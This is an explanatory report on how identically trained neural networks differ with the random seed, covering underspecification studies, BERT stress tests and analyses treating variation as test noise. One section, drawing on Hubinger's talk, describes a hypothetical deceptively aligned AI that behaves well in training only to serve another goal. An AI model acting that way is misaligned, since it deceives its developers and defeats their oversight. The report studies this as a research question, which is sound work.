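# Differences between identically trained AI models as evidence of how precisely training hits its target

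## Training runs, random seeds and what it means to hit a target

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The number of weights ranges from a few thousand in a toy network to many billions in a large language model. A developer chooses data, a design for the network and a scoring rule, and a program then adjusts the weights until the network scores well. Several steps of that program depend on chance, so a developer who runs it twice gets two different models. The two usually score about equally on ordinary tests, yet they can behave differently in situations that neither the training data nor the tests contained. Researchers disagree about whether such differences show how precisely training produces the behaviour its designers intended.

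### What a training run does

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and it produces one model. To train a network to sort pictures, for example, a program gives it random starting weights, feeds it a small batch of labelled pictures and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. The program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch. It moves every weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process with the next batch, typically for many thousands of steps.

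Language models start out the same way, but with text instead of pictures. The network predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the right answer is whatever comes next in the text. Developers call this stage pre-training and usually add shorter stages after it. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rewards some of the attempts, and the updates make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

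In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) uses the term "training configuration" for everything a run needs apart from its random seed: the dataset, the network design, the method of updating the weights and all the settings. The random seed is the starting value from which a computer calculates the run's "random" numbers, so the same seed gives the same starting weights and the same order of data. In this report, identically trained models share a configuration but have different seeds.

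### Where chance enters

The most obvious source of randomness is the starting weights. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) describes the usual method, in which the program draws each weight from a bell curve centred on zero. The order of the data is also random. Each batch is a random handful from a shuffled dataset, so each step follows a slightly different estimate of the gradient, and every later step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. Many procedures also alter the training examples at random (flipping or cropping a picture, say), or switch off random parts of the network at each step, a technique called dropout.

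Reinforcement learning adds its own randomness, because the model is trained on its own randomly sampled attempts. If an odd method happens to succeed early, it is rewarded, and the model tries it more often in later training. How much this matters seems to depend on what one measures. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs that started from the same partly trained model and differed only in the order of tasks and the sampled attempts. They succeeded on 44%, 42% and 43% of out-of-distribution tasks. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured a subtler property, which it calls behavioural dependence, and reports values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for three runs with the same reward. The sign changed with the seed, and the differences between seeds were larger than the difference between the two reward designs being compared.

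Hardware also introduces variation that no random seed controls. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can come out slightly different from a + (b + c). Graphics chips split long sums among many small processors, and for some operations the order of addition changes from one run to the next. Summers and Dinneen found that this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003% in one test. Engineers can switch this variation off, but doing so reduced speed by roughly 15% in the software library that Summers and Dinneen tested.

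Training amplifies even a discrepancy of 0.003%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes runs that kept the starting weights, the data order and everything else constant. The resulting models agreed exactly when trained on ordinary processors, but on graphics chips the weights drifted apart within 100 steps, and the finished models disagreed on a significant number of predictions. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent produced about as much disagreement as using a new seed. Jordan repeated that experiment and got the same result, though it depends on how long training lasts.

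It may therefore make little sense to ask which source of chance causes the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) provides a check, using small language models with 300 million weights. When both the starting weights and the data order varied, the final loss had a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of 0.0082. It was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two sources acted independently, they should combine to about 0.0105. Each figure rests on only five models, so the shortfall could be luck, but it fits the idea that any small change to the training process produces almost the full scatter.

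A configuration therefore has a distribution of results, and any one model is a single draw from it. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, mapped such distributions by running 186 experiments, each with 100 seeds, on image classifiers and time-series forecasting networks. Many of the distributions were not bell-shaped, and the forecasting networks produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image classifiers. Three or four repeats could easily miss these rare bad runs.

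Cost stops people from repeatedly training large models with different seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds per size, but limits on computing power kept them to 410 million weights at most. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats varying the seed of a large language model as too expensive and proposes measuring the fluctuation among the last few saved versions of the model instead. This needs only one run, but it cannot show where a different seed would have led. As a result, there is much more evidence on repeated training for small networks than for the systems people most want to know about.

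### Several answers from one finished model

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and this variation is easy to confuse with differences between identically trained models. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

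Operators can remove this chance by always taking the most probable token, a setting known as temperature zero, but answers may still differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which engineers sent one model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero, asking it to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. Rounding was again the cause, because a server processes many users' requests together and the number of requests changes the order of the additions. Once the engineers fixed that order, all 1,000 answers matched.

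*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which arises because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different score. Either kind can make two equally good models score differently, so a comparison of seeds has to rule out both.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, show how to separate test noise from real differences between models. They fine-tuned the same speech recogniser six times, changing only the seed, and compared error rates across groups of speakers. For Black speakers, whom the system served worst, the error rate ranged over 4.68 percentage points between seeds. The usual margin of error, calculated by resampling the test recordings for a single run, was 1.76 points wide. They then enlarged a separate test of accents from 2,333 recordings to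 8,998. The margin of error on their measure of inequality between accents shrank ninefold, but the scatter between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22, so the scatter reflected a real difference between the models.

### Two rules that fit the same cases

Models that all learn the same data well can still differ, because more than one rule can fit that data. Suppose a company trains a robot in a simulated warehouse to fetch a parcel. The simulator generates thousands of layouts, but by mistake it always puts the parcel on a yellow shelf. At least two rules earn full marks: "go to the parcel" and "go to the yellow shelf". The company then tests the robot on 1,000 new layouts from the same simulator. This is an in-distribution test, meaning that the test cases come from the same source as the training data. A robot following either rule scores 100%, so the company can't use the score to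 determine which rule the robot learned.

Now somebody puts the parcel on a grey shelf and leaves the yellow one empty. The new layout is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs systematically from the training data, and the rules now lead to different behavior. A stress test is an evaluation on out-of-distribution cases that is meant to reveal which rule a model has learned. (Some researchers use the term more widely, to include a breakdown of ordinary test results by subgroup.) The stress test probes the robot's disposition, which is how it tends to behave across situations, including ones absent from training. A goal is one kind of disposition. A robot with the goal of fetching parcels would keep fetching them after somebody had moved the shelves.

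Suppose the company trains ten robots with ten seeds, and seven go to the parcel while three go to the empty yellow shelf. Nothing in the data favoured one rule over the other, so chance differences between the runs determined which rule each robot learned. The training procedure is underspecified, meaning that it could return many models that score equally well but behave differently in other situations. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) popularised this sense of the term.

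The speech recogniser of Ginjala and colleagues is a real case. Its six seeds differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on held-out recordings from the same collection as the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The seed that scored best on the held-out recordings scored worst on Common Voice, so a developer choosing by the ordinary test would have picked the wrong model for unfamiliar recordings. All six runs started from the same released weights, so the differences came only from data order, dropout and perhaps some hardware noise.

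### A tight group and a centred group

If all ten warehouse robots had gone to the yellow shelf, their behavior would have been consistent, but the product would have been worse. Target shooting illustrates the difference between inconsistency and consistent error. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein ask the reader to imagine teams of five friends who share a rifle and fire one shot each. One team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Another team's shots are widely scattered, with the bull's-eye roughly at their center.

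If each training run is a shot at a target, the intended disposition is the bull's-eye. Spread is how much a disposition varies between runs of the same procedure, or how widely the shots scatter. Systematic error is the distance between the procedure's average outcome and the intended one, or how far the centre of the group lies from the bull's-eye. Aim is how close the procedure's outcomes come to the intended disposition, which depends on both spread and systematic error.

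Some made-up scores show why one number will not do. Let the score be the share of stress-test layouts in which a robot fetches the parcel, with 100 as the intended result. Five runs of one procedure score 70, 72, 68, 71 and 69. Five runs of another score 100, 100, 40, 95 and 15. Both average 70, so both have a systematic error of 30 points. The spread is tiny in one case and enormous in the other, and a company that buys a single robot faces quite different risks. (The shooting picture also flatters matters slightly. When the intended result sits at the end of the scale, as 100 does here, runs can miss in only one direction, and any spread pulls the average off target too.)

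Kahneman and colleagues also point out that someone who sees only the back of the target, with no bull's-eye on it, can tell how scattered the shots are but not whether they are centred in the right place. Similarly, anyone who trains a model several times can measure the spread by comparing the resulting models with one another, without specifying the right behaviour. Measuring systematic error requires specifying the intended disposition and building a test that would expose a departure from it. Labels serve both purposes fairly well for an image classifier, but for something like honesty in a language model, both steps are hard.

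### The question and three answers to it

Much of the interest in this comes from AI safety, where the disposition in question is a system's goal. One old argument starts from how many goals are possible. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, holds that the space of possible designs includes arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal. As Ngo (2021) points out in *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, this is a claim about which minds could exist. Developers do not pick systems from that space at random, but they do not set goals exactly either. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes at length the character it wants its Claude models to have, but acknowledges that "our training methods remain imperfect and imprecise".

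If training neither picks a model's goals at random nor sets them exactly, it makes sense to ask how precisely it hits its target. One way to find out might be to train the same model many times, put every copy through the same stress tests and measure how much the copies differ, though people disagree about what the result would mean.

One view is that wide differences between identically trained models are evidence that training is imprecise, since at most one of several different dispositions can be exactly what the developer intended. A rival view, which relies on measurements like Jordan's, is that most of the variation is noise from finite tests and borderline cases, and that the underlying models are very nearly equivalent. A third view is that the most important errors are those every run shares, which comparing runs can't detect.

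## The view that variation between runs shows poor aim

A random seed contains no information about what a developer wants. If changing the seed changes a behaviour that matters, then the data, the network design and the scoring rule did not fully determine that behaviour, and a model that gets it right does so partly by luck. This is the main reason to treat differences between identically trained models as a sign of poor aim.

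D'Amour and colleagues, a group of about 40 researchers mostly at Google, made the argument most fully in a paper released in 2020 and published in revised form in a journal in 2022. They were concerned about whether people could rely on products such as medical software. In MIT Technology Review's *The way we train AI is fundamentally flawed* (2020), D'Amour said that researchers were asking "more of machine-learning models than we are able to guarantee".

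### An epidemic forecast that depends on its starting point

The argument is easiest to follow in a model with only two adjustable numbers. D’Amour and colleagues used a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. Three equations describe how the groups change over time:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

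dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D is the average number of days they remain infectious. The researchers generated a whole epidemic from these equations, then had a fitting program estimate β and D from only the early infection counts. The equations were exactly right for the data, so the program only had to recover two numbers.

The program can't reliably do it. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the middle equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early counts determine this rate, but not the individual values of β and D.

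Two epidemics can grow at the same rate early on and reach very different peaks. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. An illness that lasts one day (D = 1) with β = 1.1 would produce that growth, and so would one that lasts 20 days (D = 20) with β = 0.15. At first, each case leads to β × D new cases, which is 1.1 for the brief illness and 3 for the long one. Infections peak when the susceptible share of the population falls to 1/(βD), which happens after 9% of people have caught the brief illness or 67% have caught the long one. At the peak, about 0.4% of the population is infected at once with the brief illness, compared with about 30% with the long one.

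The fitting program starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step to reduce the error, much as a program trains a neural network. Every pair of values with β − 1/D = 0.1 fits about equally well, so the pair the program stops at depends on the starting guess. When D’Amour and colleagues varied the starting value of D, the forecasts varied widely. Two fits that matched the early data equally well could predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

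They also found that the range of starting values affected the range of forecasts, which is a reason not to read too much into agreement between runs. If every run had started from D = 5, all the forecasts would have matched, but the early data would still have been compatible with a much higher or lower peak. Epidemiologists deal with this problem by using outside information. Studies of patients help them estimate D, and surveys of who meets whom help them estimate β.

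The same thing happens with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a linear model that predicts pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a modeller typically picks one from each cluster to represent the rest, and the versions differed in those picks. All of them were trained on data from British people and did about equally well on that group. Their accuracy varied far more on people outside it, and a version's rank on the British test was only weakly related to its rank on the other test (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation).

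They also analysed an idealised neural network mathematically. Two networks with different random weights in their first layer had indistinguishable error on ordinary data. But a small shift in the inputs, chosen to exploit one network's weights, could triple that network's error while barely affecting the other's.

### Two reasons a model can fail outside its training data

D'Amour and colleagues would expect identically trained models to share some failures on unfamiliar cases, which they call structural failures. They describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show, so the ink carried real information, and the most accurate possible predictor for that dataset would use it. Retraining with a new seed would not help.

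Underspecification produces a different pattern, because the seed affects which rule a model learns, as with the warehouse robots. Variation between runs is therefore evidence about the cause of a failure as well as its size. It indicates that scoring well on the ordinary test did not require the worst behaviour, because other runs behaved better with no loss of accuracy on that test. A developer who gets one of the worse models could have got a better one from the same procedure.

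On this view, a difference between runs is a fault only when it affects behaviour the application depends on. D'Amour and colleagues think modern networks are so complex that some aspect of their behaviour will almost certainly be underspecified. The journal version of their paper defines the procedure to include both training and the tests a developer uses to approve a model, so a developer can reduce underspecification by testing for more of the behaviour that matters, even without changing how the network learns.

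### The retraining protocol

Unlike the equally good values of β and D, the equally good solutions for a network with millions of weights can't be written down, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They trained the same network several times, usually changing only the seed, and confirmed that the resulting models scored almost equally on an ordinary test. Then they ran stress tests related to the intended use and measured how much the scores varied between models.

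They compared the size of the variation with the scatter on the ordinary test or with the gaps between different network designs. They also measured whether ordinary scores predicted stress-test scores, because if so, a developer could keep the model with the best ordinary score. Finally, they looked for signs that the models differed systematically and not just through test noise.

They expected this method to underestimate the problem. Developers make many other choices for convenience, such as the batch size and the method of updating the weights. Varying those too would probably have produced a wider range of behaviour.

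### Image classifiers

Their main test on images used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. Some of the stress tests used ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage, such as blur or pixelation. Another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The figures below are average accuracies in per cent, each followed by the standard deviation between models.

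| Test | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

ResNet-50's performance varied about 22 times as much between runs on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. This was the largest ratio, and the ratio for brightness was about three. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a summary for a wider audience, D'Amour and Heller (2021) wrote that performance on some tests varied by "orders of magnitude more" than on the ordinary test, which somewhat overstates these figures.

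Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, liked the argument but found the image experiments less compelling. Shah wrote in the *Alignment Newsletter* that even the outlier, a standard deviation of 2.4 points, is not huge when the images have changed so much. This seems fair for ObjectNet, where the ResNet-50 models differed by only a few tenths of a point. But the 2.4 points came from pixelated images, where it is about an eighth of the average score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 models would be around 11 points apart, which could matter to someone who buys only one. The models' shared loss was still much larger, since pixelation cut average accuracy by 56 points.

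The ObjectNet results are better evidence that the differences between models were real, though small. D'Amour and colleagues compared the scatter between models with the scatter expected if the same errors were distributed among them at random. On the ordinary test, random errors would produce at least as much scatter as observed about 20% of the time for ResNet-50 and 47% of the time for BiT. On ObjectNet, the figure was 0.2% for ResNet-50 and even lower for BiT. The models therefore differed systematically on unfamiliar images, even though their differences on ordinary images looked like chance. Pairs of models also gave different answers much more often on ObjectNet.

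A developer could not have found the best models by looking at ordinary scores. For the damaged images, D'Amour and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's ordinary score and its stress-test score. For ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50, which could be due to chance, and 0.47 for BiT, which probably reflects a real relation.

BiT also shows that more data and a bigger network do not remove the variation. Its average accuracy was much higher than ResNet-50's on every stress test, and its scatter on pixelated images was a third as large, but its scatter on the contrast test was more than twice as large. All 30 copies of BiT started from the same pre-trained network, so these figures leave out any variation that a new pre-training seed would have added.

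### Medical models

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times, with different seeds, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They then tested the ten models on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. The models' accuracy varied more on these photographs than on the ordinary test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test, but the smaller sample did not seem to explain the difference (p = 0.007, meaning that chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time). Two of the models gave about equally trustworthy probabilities on every familiar camera but clearly differed in trustworthiness on the new one.

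The evidence from a network that identifies skin conditions is weaker. The researchers again trained ten copies and compared their accuracy on patients with different skin types. The scatter between models was consistent with sampling noise for three of the four types tested, but larger than expected for type IV on a standard six-point scale (p = 0.03). Even if sampling noise caused all the scatter, there would be about an 11% chance of at least one result that extreme in four comparisons, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

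Their hospital example shows more clearly how models can rely on different information. They retrained a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using records from 703,782 patients. Doctors often order blood tests at particular times or in particular combinations because of hospital routine or because they are already worried about a patient. A model can learn from those patterns as well as from the test results, but the patterns may differ at another hospital.

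The researchers trained 15 models, five seeds for each of three network designs, and all had similar scores on the ordinary test. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. The models got worse on average and their scores spread out. Of two models that differed only in their seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes. The altered records also reversed some of each model's decisions about whether to raise an alarm, mostly for different patients or at different times. (The test is imperfect, since kidney function itself varies somewhat over the day.)

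In a preliminary experiment, D’Amour and colleagues removed the time information before training, and the resulting model did just as well on the ordinary test. The original training procedure had therefore allowed the model to rely on that information, though accuracy did not require it.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The largest differences come from language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer, which turned BERT's output into an answer.

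The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor", because the subject and object are swapped. But in the training data, pairs of sentences that share many words tend to be entailments, so a model can do well by answering "entails" whenever all the words in the second sentence appear in the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer in the example, where both sentences contain the same words.

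The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 got 6,526 of the 9,815 test examples right and 526 wrong. Yet their accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%. It ranged from 4% to 76% on a related type of sentence, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which does not entail "The doctors saw the manager".

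The models were fairly consistent in five of the stress test's six main categories. In three of these, a shortcut gives the right answer, and every model scored at least 93%. In the other two, a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and no model scored above 24%. Even in the sixth category, where scores varied much more, none of the 100 models got more than 4% of passive sentences right. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", they nearly always accepted "The senators helped the managers".

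Guessing would score 50% on this stress test, so even the best model's 66% on swapped sentences was poor. None of the 100 runs came close to the intended rule. The runs varied widely, and their average was also far from the target.

McCoy and colleagues explain the scatter by picturing a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill, and the landscape probably has many low points that are about equally attractive. The starting position and the order of the examples determine which one a run reaches, a choice that McCoy and colleagues call "essentially arbitrary". To reduce the scatter, they suggest using networks with stronger built-in preferences for some rules, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. They also point out that children tend to arrive at similar grammar despite hearing very different sentences.

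McCoy and colleagues expected the variation to be even greater if the pre-training seed changed as well. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with a larger version of BERT (340 million weights). They pre-trained it with five seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times, again producing 100 models. Accuracy on the ordinary test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. Stress-test results again varied widely, and models' ordinary scores were almost uncorrelated with their results on the sentences McCoy and colleagues had used (rank correlation 0.07). The pre-training seed also made a difference that persisted after fine-tuning.

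Further tests measured how far the models relied on gender stereotypes. In one, each model scored how similar "a doctor is walking" was to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". D'Amour and colleagues repeated this for many professions and compared the results with the share of women in each. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models. In a second task, identifying whom a pronoun referred to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between different types of model, so changing the seed had about as much effect as changing the design. On both tasks, the models' ordinary scores were close together and only weakly related to their reliance on gender.

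BERT is older and much smaller than current chatbots, so the size of these differences may not carry over to newer systems. But the experiments show that two language models can be almost equally accurate on ordinary text and still rely on different cues.

### Is this only a lack of skill?

Someone could accept all these results and still doubt that they show anything about a model's goals. Heavy pixelation makes a picture hard to recognise, and some networks may just handle it better than others. Ten students who sit an exam well above their level will also get different marks, but that isn't evidence that they wanted different things.

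This objection seems largely right for the damaged photographs. The networks could have produced those results without learning different rules, and a small difference in how well each one detects edges or textures might be enough to explain them.

It is less convincing for the swapped sentences, which are short and made of common words. A model confused by them would get about half right. A model that scores 0% gets every one wrong, which suggests that it is consistently applying the wrong rule. The models that scored between the extremes may have used a mixture of rules, or applied the shortcut only to certain sentences.

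Later researchers found signs of this difference inside the models. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja and colleagues took the models that had done best and worst on these sentences and gradually blended the weights of one into those of another. Two models are well connected if the loss stays low throughout, which means they lie in the same valley of the loss landscape. Models that relied on the word-overlap shortcut connected well with one another but tended to connect poorly with the better models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better models as using features of sentence structure and the others as treating a sentence more like an unordered bag of words, and it traces the difference mainly to the later layers. So at least some of these models had learned different ways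 of doing the task, rather than learning the same way more or less well.

That is not the same as having different goals. A sentence classifier answers one question at a time and needn't be trying to bring anything about. McCoy and colleagues drew conclusions about how models represent syntax. D'Amour and colleagues wrote about "inductive biases", the tendencies that shape how a model extends its training to new cases, and whether these suit a particular application. Neither group said that its models had goals, or that a more capable system's goals would vary with the seed.

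People working on AI safety made that connection. Shah wrote that worries about inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its developers intended, are mainly worries about underspecification. Several goals might produce the same good behaviour in training, just as several rules fitted McCoy's training sentences.

In a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger cited the 100 BERT models as evidence for high path dependence, meaning that identical training procedures can produce very different models because of what happens during training. The talk was about systems that behave well in training only because doing so serves some other purpose. While being trained, such a system would look the same as one that had the intended goal, so which of the two a developer gets would depend on the inductive biases of the training process.

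Hubinger also gave evidence on the other side, including networks that learn arithmetic badly for a long time and then settle on exactly the right method, and leaned slightly towards low path dependence overall. The concern about deception did not rest on variation between runs. In another of Hubinger's examples, a network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and could use either colour or shape to do it. Such networks consistently use colour, so a developer who wanted them to sort by shape would get the wrong rule every time.

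Reward models link seeds to goals more directly. They learn from human preferences and then score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, so they help define what the language model is rewarded for. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* reports that reward models with similar performance on ordinary data could give very different scores to the answers a language model produced in training. Two runs of the same procedure may therefore be training towards different targets. The differences in scoring carried over into the finished language models, which depended heavily on the seed used in pre-training.

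## The view that most variation between runs is noise

If most of the variation between identically trained models is luck on borderline test questions, it is poor evidence that training is imprecise.

The best evidence for this view comes from image classifiers. Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures in ten categories, for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs (passes through the training data). Jordan repeated each training length 60,000 times with different seeds and tested all 240,000 networks on the same 10,000 pictures.

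After 64 epochs the networks got 94.42% of the CIFAR-10 pictures right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best seed scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. For most of CIFAR-10's history the two best published methods have differed by less than a point, so a researcher could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

### Lucky seeds on new pictures

Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. After 4 epochs of training they did, but after 64 the correlation had almost disappeared, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

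The quarter of networks that scored highest on the first half of the pictures beat the average by only 0.02 points on the second half. If the scores follow a bell curve, those networks must have beaten the average by about 0.27 points on the first half, so more than 90% of their advantage disappeared on the second. Retraining many times and keeping the best scorer would therefore achieve almost nothing.

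### One coin toss per picture

Jordan explains the variation by treating each picture as a separate biased coin. Some pictures are easy and nearly every run gets them right, while others could go either way. Knowing that a run got one picture wrong barely helps you predict whether it will get another wrong.

From this assumption, we can predict how much the scores should vary. Let ε be the share of runs that get a particular picture wrong, and let each run's result be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The average result is ε. Squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged, so the average of the squares is also ε. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is ε − ε², or ε(1 − ε).

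When errors are independent, the variance of their total is the sum of the separate variances. The error rate is the total divided by the number of pictures, n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². So:

predicted variance of the error rate = (1/n²) Σ ε(1 − ε)

A picture that every run gets right or every run gets wrong adds nothing to the sum, while one that half the runs get wrong adds the most, 0.25. For the 64-epoch networks the sum is about 210, the same as if fair coin tosses had decided 840 of the 10,000 pictures. The square root of 210 is 14.5, so the number of errors should have a standard deviation of 14.5 pictures, or 0.145% of the test, compared with the 0.149% that Jordan observed.

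The prediction uses each picture's error rate but no information about which errors occur together, so the close match means that errors hardly cluster in particular runs. Individual pairs of pictures fit this too. In one pair, 36.2% of runs got the first picture right and 60.7% got the second right. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among nearly 50 million possible pairs, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

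The assumption fails for short training. After 4 epochs, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.22%, but the actual value was 0.56%, so some of those networks really were better than others.

### How much of the variation is real

Suppose the test contained an unlimited supply of pictures from the same source. Luck on individual pictures would average out, but a network that was really better would stay ahead. Jordan proves that subtracting the coin-toss variance from the observed variance gives an estimate of this real part:

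true variance ≈ observed variance − (1/n²) Σ ε(1 − ε)

The exact formula multiplies the result by n/(n − 1), which makes no practical difference for 10,000 pictures. For the 64-epoch networks, 0.149² − 0.145² is about 0.0012, and its square root is about 0.034. Jordan gets a true standard deviation of 0.033 points from unrounded figures. The variance in true quality is therefore about 20 times smaller than the variance in test scores, and the standard deviation is between four and five times smaller.

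Jordan also shows that scores should vary by a predictable amount even when every run is equally good. For a task with two possible answers, the variance should be about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. If a classifier gets 5% of 10,000 pictures wrong, its accuracy should have a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points between runs. The formula fitted 511 such tasks built from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

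Some of the real variation seems to come from poor tuning. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and Jordan got the best accuracy with a rate of 0.5. Doubling that rate raised the standard deviation of test scores only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but it raised the estimated true variance fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that adds no significant real variation.

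The evidence for language models is similar but less direct. *Signal and Noise* describes 20 training runs of a model with a billion weights, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks on which these runs differed most were largely those on which a single run's score varied most between its last few saved versions (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 is a perfect fit). One would expect this if much of the difference between runs were ordinary fluctuation, although a correlation can't show that the finished models were equally good.

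Networks with equal accuracy can give different answers. Jordan trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks for 128 epochs with different seeds, and the two networks in each pair disagreed on 5.19% of the test pictures. On the noise view, these disagreements nearly cancel out in the overall score, but that is little help to someone who cares about one particular picture.

### When training itself is unstable

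One of the two exceptions Jordan reports is training that sometimes goes badly wrong. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a standard task about pairs of sentences. The smaller one's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the formula gives a true figure of only 0.21. The larger one's figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation was real, and its accuracy could vary by more than 15 points. In this case it does make sense to train several times and keep the best model.

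This exception doesn't weaken the noise view much, because a developer can see on an ordinary test that a run has gone wrong and discard it. Failed runs also can't explain the differences among the hundred BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained, because those models all scored within 1.2 points of one another on the ordinary test.

### When the test differs from the training data

The other exception matters more here. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on ImageNet and tested them on five sets of pictures. One is the ordinary test set. Another, ImageNet-V2, is a later attempt to collect the same kind of photographs as the original. The other three differ from the training data on purpose. The table gives the estimated true standard deviation for each set, after removing the coin-toss part, and compares the variance (the standard deviation squared)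 with that of the ordinary test set.

| Test pictures | True standard deviation (points) | Variance relative to the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test | 0.034 | 1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 | 4 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 | 28 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 | 28 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 | 57 |

So the models differed measurably on unfamiliar pictures, though they were nearly equal on familiar ones. D'Amour and colleagues had found the same pattern on ObjectNet with a different network. The differences are small even on ImageNet-Sketch, where Jordan expects a group of 50 runs to contain, on average, only one pair that differs by more than a point.

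A run that did well on one kind of unfamiliar picture was not generally better on others. The strongest correlation was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketches, but even there one score accounted for only 14% of the variation in the other. For every other pair of test sets, the figure was under 1%. Test noise weakens these correlations somewhat, but there is no sign that some random seeds make a network more robust in general.

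Jordan says the reason for the extra variation is unknown, but points to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that may explain part of it. They studied a simple linear classifier tested on inputs with features that never occur in training. The training data doesn't determine the weight of such a feature, so the weight depends heavily on its random starting value. This makes no difference on familiar inputs, because they don't contain the feature.

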